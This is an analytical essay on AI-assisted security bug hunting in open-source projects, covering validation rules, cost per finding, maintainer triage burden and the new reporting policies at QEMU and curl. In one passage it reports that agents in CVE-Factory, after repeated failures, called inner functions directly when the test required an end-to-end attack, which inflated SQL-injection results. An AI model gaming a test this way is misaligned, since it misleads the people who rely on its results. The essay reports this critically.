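A run is only as informative as the rule that separates correct from incorrect behaviour. For memory errors, the sanitizer supplies the rule. For most other faults, somebody has to state it:

| Fault class | What a test can observe | What someone must state first |
|---|---|---|
| Memory errors | A sanitizer's error message | Usually nothing |
| Command injection | An injected command runs and, for example, creates a file | Who controls the input, and whether they may run commands anyway |
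| Access control | A user reads or changes a record | Who is allowed to do so |
| Cryptographic design | A secret, or a difference between two responses | What attackers can observe and what must stay hidden |
| Race conditions | A crash or wrong result when events happen in a certain order | Which results are acceptable for every order |

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that its early LLM audits of Firefox, which only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. Agents that write and run test cases changed this, although the models had also improved greatly by then. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*, Mozilla's Brian Grinstead calls the process extremely reliable at removing false positives if it has a clearly defined success condition. He adds that memory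 corruption is especially easy to validate.

A sanitizer also identifies the kind of memory error, which reviewers often get wrong. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight agents reviewed a change to curl that left a pointer to freed memory. All eight reported a problem in the right file, but four described it as a memory leak. AddressSanitizer would have reported a use-after-free once a test triggered the bug. On average, the agents found nearly three-quarters of the memory errors in the study but only about half of the logic errors. Logic errors, which are hard to test for, also seem harder to find by reading, though the two kinds of error came from different mixes of projects.

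Tests for other classes of flaw can be just as reliable if the rule they check is right. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) uses prepared attacks to test applications for flaws such as data exposure and excessive privileges. Its developers repeated 100 positive results by hand, 20 from each of five classes, and confirmed every one. The true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. But the developers already understood the flaws they were testing for, so the result doesn't show that an agent can work out an unfamiliar project's rules.

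The same caution applies to *CVE-Factory*'s results by vulnerability class. Its agents correctly reproduced more than 75% of both access-control flaws and memory errors, and 69.5% of cross-site scripting flaws. They probably did well on access control because the description of a known vulnerability already states which rule the program broke. SQL injection had a false-positive rate of 37.9%. The tests were supposed to send the attack through the whole application, from the web page to the database, but agents that kept failing often called the inner functions directly.

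Cryptographic claims need especially precise rules. The test that refuted the OpenSSL finding compared only returned values, so it would not have detected a difference in response time. Detecting one would have required many careful measurements. Running the program doesn't help at all with some claims, such as the claim that a hashing algorithm is too weak.

Race conditions are hard to confirm by running code because the same test can pass many times and then fail. If a race occurs in one run out of 1,000, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 independent runs will miss it, and it takes about 3,000 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) studies races that corrupt memory in Windows components. It counts a race as validated only if a proof of concept causes an invalid memory access that a debugger records. This signal is clear, but the rule would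 miss a race that lets somebody withdraw the same money twice.

### Cost per verified finding

AnyPoC's costs work out to about $16 per valid PoC with Claude Code and $8 with Codex, on a test set where half the reports were true. The cost per valid PoC rises when fewer reports are true. At the same cost per report, checking 2,700 reports would cost between $7,000 and $13,600, or roughly $60 to $110 for each of the 121 new bugs. The actual cost may have been lower, because the analyser can reject false reports cheaply and the campaign used a mix of models.

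Agarwal spent about $250 on an LLM subscription for the 31-day project, or about $62 for each of the four CVEs, but subscription prices don't reflect how much computing the agents used. Dong and colleagues count tokens instead. InfraScope used about 2.2 million for each true finding and Claude Code about 15 million. Both the dollar and token figures include the search as well as the checks, but not the time people spent setting up the projects, examining the PoCs and reporting the bugs.

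## Human triage and its cost

Triage means deciding whether a reported finding is real, how serious it is and what to do about it. Models and tests can do part of this work, but a project's maintainers usually make the final decision, and their time can easily cost more than the scan.

### What people decide

A working proof of concept shows that a fault can occur, but not that it matters to the project. QEMU, which runs virtual machines and emulates other processors, has a component called TCG that translates one processor's instructions into another's. *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026) explains that the project excludes TCG from its security boundary because nobody wrote it with security in mind. A scanner could find and demonstrate a real memory error in TCG, and QEMU would still treat it as an ordinary bug. A threat model given to the scanner can settle clear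 cases like this in advance, but people have to judge the cases it doesn't cover.

People also judge whether the conditions for an attack could occur outside a test. The report on curl's HTTP/2 use-after-free came with a complete environment for reproducing the attack. According to Stenberg, a real attack would require the victim to upload roughly 135 KB to a malicious server with a valid certificate. The program's memory would also have to follow a pattern that differs between Linux distributions, and the attacker's data would have to fit into about 23 bytes. A tester can set up these conditions, but only someone who knows how people use curl can estimate how likely they are. The team thought a real attack would be extremely difficult and took that into account in its rating.

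Finally, somebody has to recognise when a report describes a flaw the project already knows about. Software can match two reports that name the same function, but reports of the same mistake may describe different functions and symptoms.

### Time per accepted finding

If each finding takes time *t* to assess and the project accepts a share *p* of them, then

time per accepted finding = *t* / *p*.

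Reviewing the 45 vulnerability reports that curl got from OSS-Scanner would take 22.5 hours at 30 minutes each. The maintainers accepted 11% as vulnerabilities, so the review time would be 4.5 hours per accepted vulnerability. With a 90% acceptance rate, it would be about 33 minutes. But 41 of the 45 reports described real bugs, and if all of those count, the review time is also about 33 minutes per finding. Whether the scan was a good use of the maintainers' time therefore depends on how much they value fixes for ordinary bugs.

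Thirty minutes is a low estimate for curl. In the slides for his October talk, Stenberg put the work at "hours to days per issue", and several people usually take part. If three people spent two hours each on every report, the batch would take 270 hours, or 54 hours per accepted vulnerability.

The formula also assumes that rejecting a finding takes as long as accepting one. If an accepted finding takes time *a* and a rejected one takes time *r*, the time per accepted finding is

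*a* + *r*(1 − *p*) / *p*.

curl rejected eight claims of a vulnerability for each one it accepted. Suppose that an accepted report takes two hours. If the team can reject each of the others in 10 minutes, the total is 3 hours and 20 minutes per accepted vulnerability. If each rejection takes an hour, the total is 10 hours. A low acceptance rate is therefore much more tolerable when the wrong reports are obviously wrong.

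The number of reports matters too, because volunteers have limited time. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimates that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once. At 30 minutes each, three reports take an hour and a half, and 300 take almost four working weeks. Robinson adds that many submitters can't answer follow-up questions about the flaw, so the maintainer has to work out the answers. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes the same imbalance for code contributions, which AI has made easier to create but not to review.

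### Contrast Security's $128,000 estimate

The best-known estimate of triage costs, which Stenberg quotes in the October slides, is a vendor's. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a scan of a 1.8-million-line application with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. The company assumed 30 minutes per finding and $72 an hour for a security engineer:

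3,560 × 0.5 × $72 ≈ $128,000.

This is a projection, since no engineer spent those 1,780 hours. Contrast Security acknowledges that many of the findings aren't worth triaging. Assessing only the 1,000 rated high-severity would cost $36,000 in engineering time, still more than a hundred times the price of the scan. The company sells security tools that monitor running applications, so it has an interest in making source code scans look expensive. It also deliberately used a simple scan, like one an analyst might put together as a side project. Its engineers examined two of the critical findings, both reported as SQL injections, and found both false. In one, the supposedly dangerous value was a constant in the code.

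A more careful scan shifts some of the cost from human triage to computing. Contrast Security estimates that running specialised agents on the same application would cost $43,000 to $107,000, or $65,000 to $150,000 with triage. Triage would then account for about $22,000 to $43,000, if the low ends of the two ranges correspond and the high ends do too. But the estimate comes from a partial scan and is hard to reconcile with the company's other test, where the same approach cost $50 for 50,000 lines. At that rate, the large application would cost $1,800. Contrast Security argues that costs grow faster than the code, but the cost per line would have to be 24 to 60 times higher to match its estimate.

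The company also tried to shorten the list with AI before people saw it. Claude reviewed 523 of its own findings, confirmed 1.1% and marked 73% as needing more analysis. A panel of three models from different developers confirmed 14.9% and left 57% undecided, so people would still have had to examine about 376 findings. When engineers reviewed the panel's results, half of the remaining findings were false. A filter that leaves this many findings undecided saves little triage time, even if its firm verdicts are good.

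### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In the MDASH pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, the two companies did much of the triage before contacting the maintainers. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, explains the steps. A Microsoft model, MAI Cyber, scanned six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft then checked the findings by hand, worked out fixes and sent private reports to the maintainers. The counts on 15 November were:

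| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Raw findings | Thousands |
| Checked reports sent to maintainers | 99 |
| Vulnerabilities fixed | 55 |
| Fixes included in an official release | 14 |

If each fix belongs to a different report, the maintainers had accepted at least 56% of the reports. The other 44 may have been waiting for attention, and 商傳媒 doesn't mention how many the maintainers rejected. By comparison, the security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported to open-source projects and 466 merged fixes, or 23%. Its programme covers 70 codebases, so the difference may reflect the projects more than the quality of the reports.

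The Microsoft researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. That works out to about an hour per report sent if one person did the checks, or nearly seven hours if all seven researchers worked on every project. Spending 30 minutes on each of even 2,000 raw findings would take 1,000 hours, more than the total in either case, so software, deduplication or a quick glance must have eliminated most of them.

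The pilot saved the maintainers a lot of reading. One of ImageMagick's maintainers said it usually takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report before starting on a fix. At that rate, the 99 reports would take 50 to 99 hours, compared with at least 1,000 hours for the raw findings. However, this saving depends on a large company paying for the checks.

Maintainers disagree about what the remaining bottleneck is. A Netty maintainer told the pilot's organisers that the problem is now fixing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, because fixes depend on the maintainers' limited time. Stenberg wrote in his slides that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Even so, 11 of the 41 real bugs from OSS-Scanner were still unfixed when he wrote about them. OSS-Scanner's suggested patches were occasionally almost right, but more often a person had to read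 the long report and write the fix.

### Long, plausible reports

Maintainers can reject a report about a nonexistent function after one search. A report about real code takes longer because they have to check its reasoning. If a report makes eight claims, one of them false, and a maintainer checks them in random order, finding the false one takes 4.5 checks on average. If all eight are true and the mistake is something the report leaves out, such as a documented limitation, checking the claims won't expose it.

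Bennée gives an example of a QEMU report that is nearly 4,000 words long and takes about 17 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The report comes with its own test program and concerns migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer. The reader can eventually work out the main point, which is that someone who tampers with the migration data can make the receiving copy of QEMU stop. Bennée found the text persuasive but couldn't tell whether the issue was critical, and expected a migration expert would have to look at it.

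As the average report improves, it becomes harder to justify skipping any of them. QEMU's developers have debated how much effort to spend on suspicious reports, because they worry about missing real flaws. One account filed 120 seemingly valid issues within minutes.

Stenberg asks reporters to begin with a short, human-written paragraph explaining the problem and the harm it causes. This saves the maintainers time, and anyone who can't write it probably doesn't understand the problem well enough to report it. A program that reproduces the problem also helps, since otherwise the maintainers have to write one.

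### New rules at QEMU and curl

Security reports to QEMU began to rise sharply around March 2026. They went to an email address handled by a single volunteer until June, when the project moved them to its ordinary bug tracker, with a confidential flag that limits access to project members. The move lets more people see unpatched flaws, but also lets more people share the triage. Bennée asks reporters to disclose their use of AI, cut speculation and repetition, concentrate on parts of QEMU that they actually use, and propose a patch. A patch is often clearer than the description, and if the patch turns into a huge redesign, the model may have misunderstood how QEMU works.

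These rules don't increase the number of experts. Nearly half of QEMU's open confidential issues are in poorly maintained code and, though triaged, will probably never be fixed. QEMU has also experimented with using LLMs to route reports to the right developer, but the developer must still decide what to do.

curl's team stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to reviewing features and improving documentation. Stenberg knew of only about one report sent by email despite the notice, and no emergency required outside help. But a month without known attacks is weak evidence that the pause was safe, as an attack on an unreported flaw could easily go unnoticed. The pause also postponed reports that people had already prepared.

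On 26 October, curl began requiring reporters to file suspected Low and Medium vulnerabilities as public issues on GitHub. Only suspected High and Critical ones stay private. A maintainer labels each new public issue for assessment, and anyone can comment on it before the team assigns a severity or decides it is just a bug. Stenberg doesn't expect each report to take less work, but hopes that more people will share it. Attackers can read about unfixed flaws for longer, which Stenberg considers acceptable for less severe ones. He thinks reporters are unlikely to publish a High one by mistake because they almost never understate a problem.

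The project's team has raised its threshold for Low vulnerabilities. It can't ignore them, because if it refused a CVE for a real one, the reporter could appeal and another organisation could assign the CVE.

Pull requests have caused curl much less trouble than vulnerability reports. According to Chiang (2026), in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, nobody has to look at a pull request until it passes all of the project's roughly 200 automated test jobs. Vulnerability reports go through no such check. The nearest equivalent would be to require a proof of concept that runs automatically, but that would have let most of OSS-Scanner's ordinary bugs through.

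### The Linux Foundation survey

*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers. About a third of projects formally allow AI-assisted contributions and a tenth ban them. The rest have no written policy or are still working on one.

In a survey, maintainers estimated that about a quarter of the pull requests they receive are low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and burnout was the maintainers' greatest concern. The survey covered code contributions, so it doesn't measure how many AI bug reports are false. It also counted low-quality and AI-generated code together, though some AI-generated code may be good. Still, the people who review these pull requests are often the same ones who triage security reports.

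Three in four maintainers use AI to help vet contributions, typically to summarise a change or look for logic errors. About a quarter have no method for checking AI-assisted code. Six in ten contributors say they read AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. That figure may be too high, because people tend to overstate how careful they are.

### How many errors people tolerate

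In a 2010 article, the developers of the static analyser Coverity set a well-known limit on the false-positive rate, the share of reports that are wrong. According to a summary by a reader called pm215 in an LWN comment of April 2026, a rate above 30% is definitely bad, and the developers aimed for less than 20%. When they had to choose, they preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more bugs. Both percentages come from experience with customers, not from an experiment.

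By this standard, four of the five commercial reviewers in Signal65's test were acceptable, and GitHub Copilot, at 36%, was not. OSS-Scanner's result on curl easily meets the standard if only findings that describe no real bug count as false (9%), but falls far short if every rejected vulnerability claim counts as false (89%).

A tool that is usually wrong can still save time if people keep reading its findings carefully. Reading a finding saves time on average if *p* is greater than *t* / *v*, where *p* is the probability that the finding is correct, *t* is the time needed to assess it, and *v* is the time that a correct finding saves. If a comment takes 3 minutes to assess and catching a real bug early saves an hour, the break-even point is 5%. At that rate, 19 out of 20 comments are wrong, and people may stop reading them carefully. Kozlowski, who put Sashiko's false positives at 80–90%,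 had stopped reading its reviews.

Early mistakes do the most damage. The Coverity developers found that customers reject a tool if its first few reports are bad, and that one embarrassing false positive makes the whole tool look stupid. If errors are independent, even a tool with a 20% error rate has a 26% chance of getting at least two of its first five findings wrong, compared with 8% for a tool with a 10% error rate. A new tool should therefore present its most reliable findings first.

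People can also trust a tool too much, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Lougher changed kernel code partly to silence an AI reviewer's false warnings. curl's maintainers caught the finding whose patch would have introduced a vulnerability, but a less experienced team might have applied the patch. A project could measure the problem by adding a few known false findings to the queue and counting how many of them its reviewers accept.

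Some developers think that even wrong review comments are useful. In a reply to pm215, LWN reader khim argued that code an LLM wrongly flags is usually tricky enough to deserve an explanatory comment or a change. khim would count a finding as a false positive only if it is obvious why the code is correct, and claimed that the false positive rate then falls to almost zero.

khim gave no data, and much of that fall comes from the new definition. The argument is reasonable for pull requests, where the author knows the code and can add a line such as "the caller has already checked for NULL" in a minute. It is much weaker for a 4,000-word security report, because a maintainer may spend hours discovering that one line of explanation was missing.
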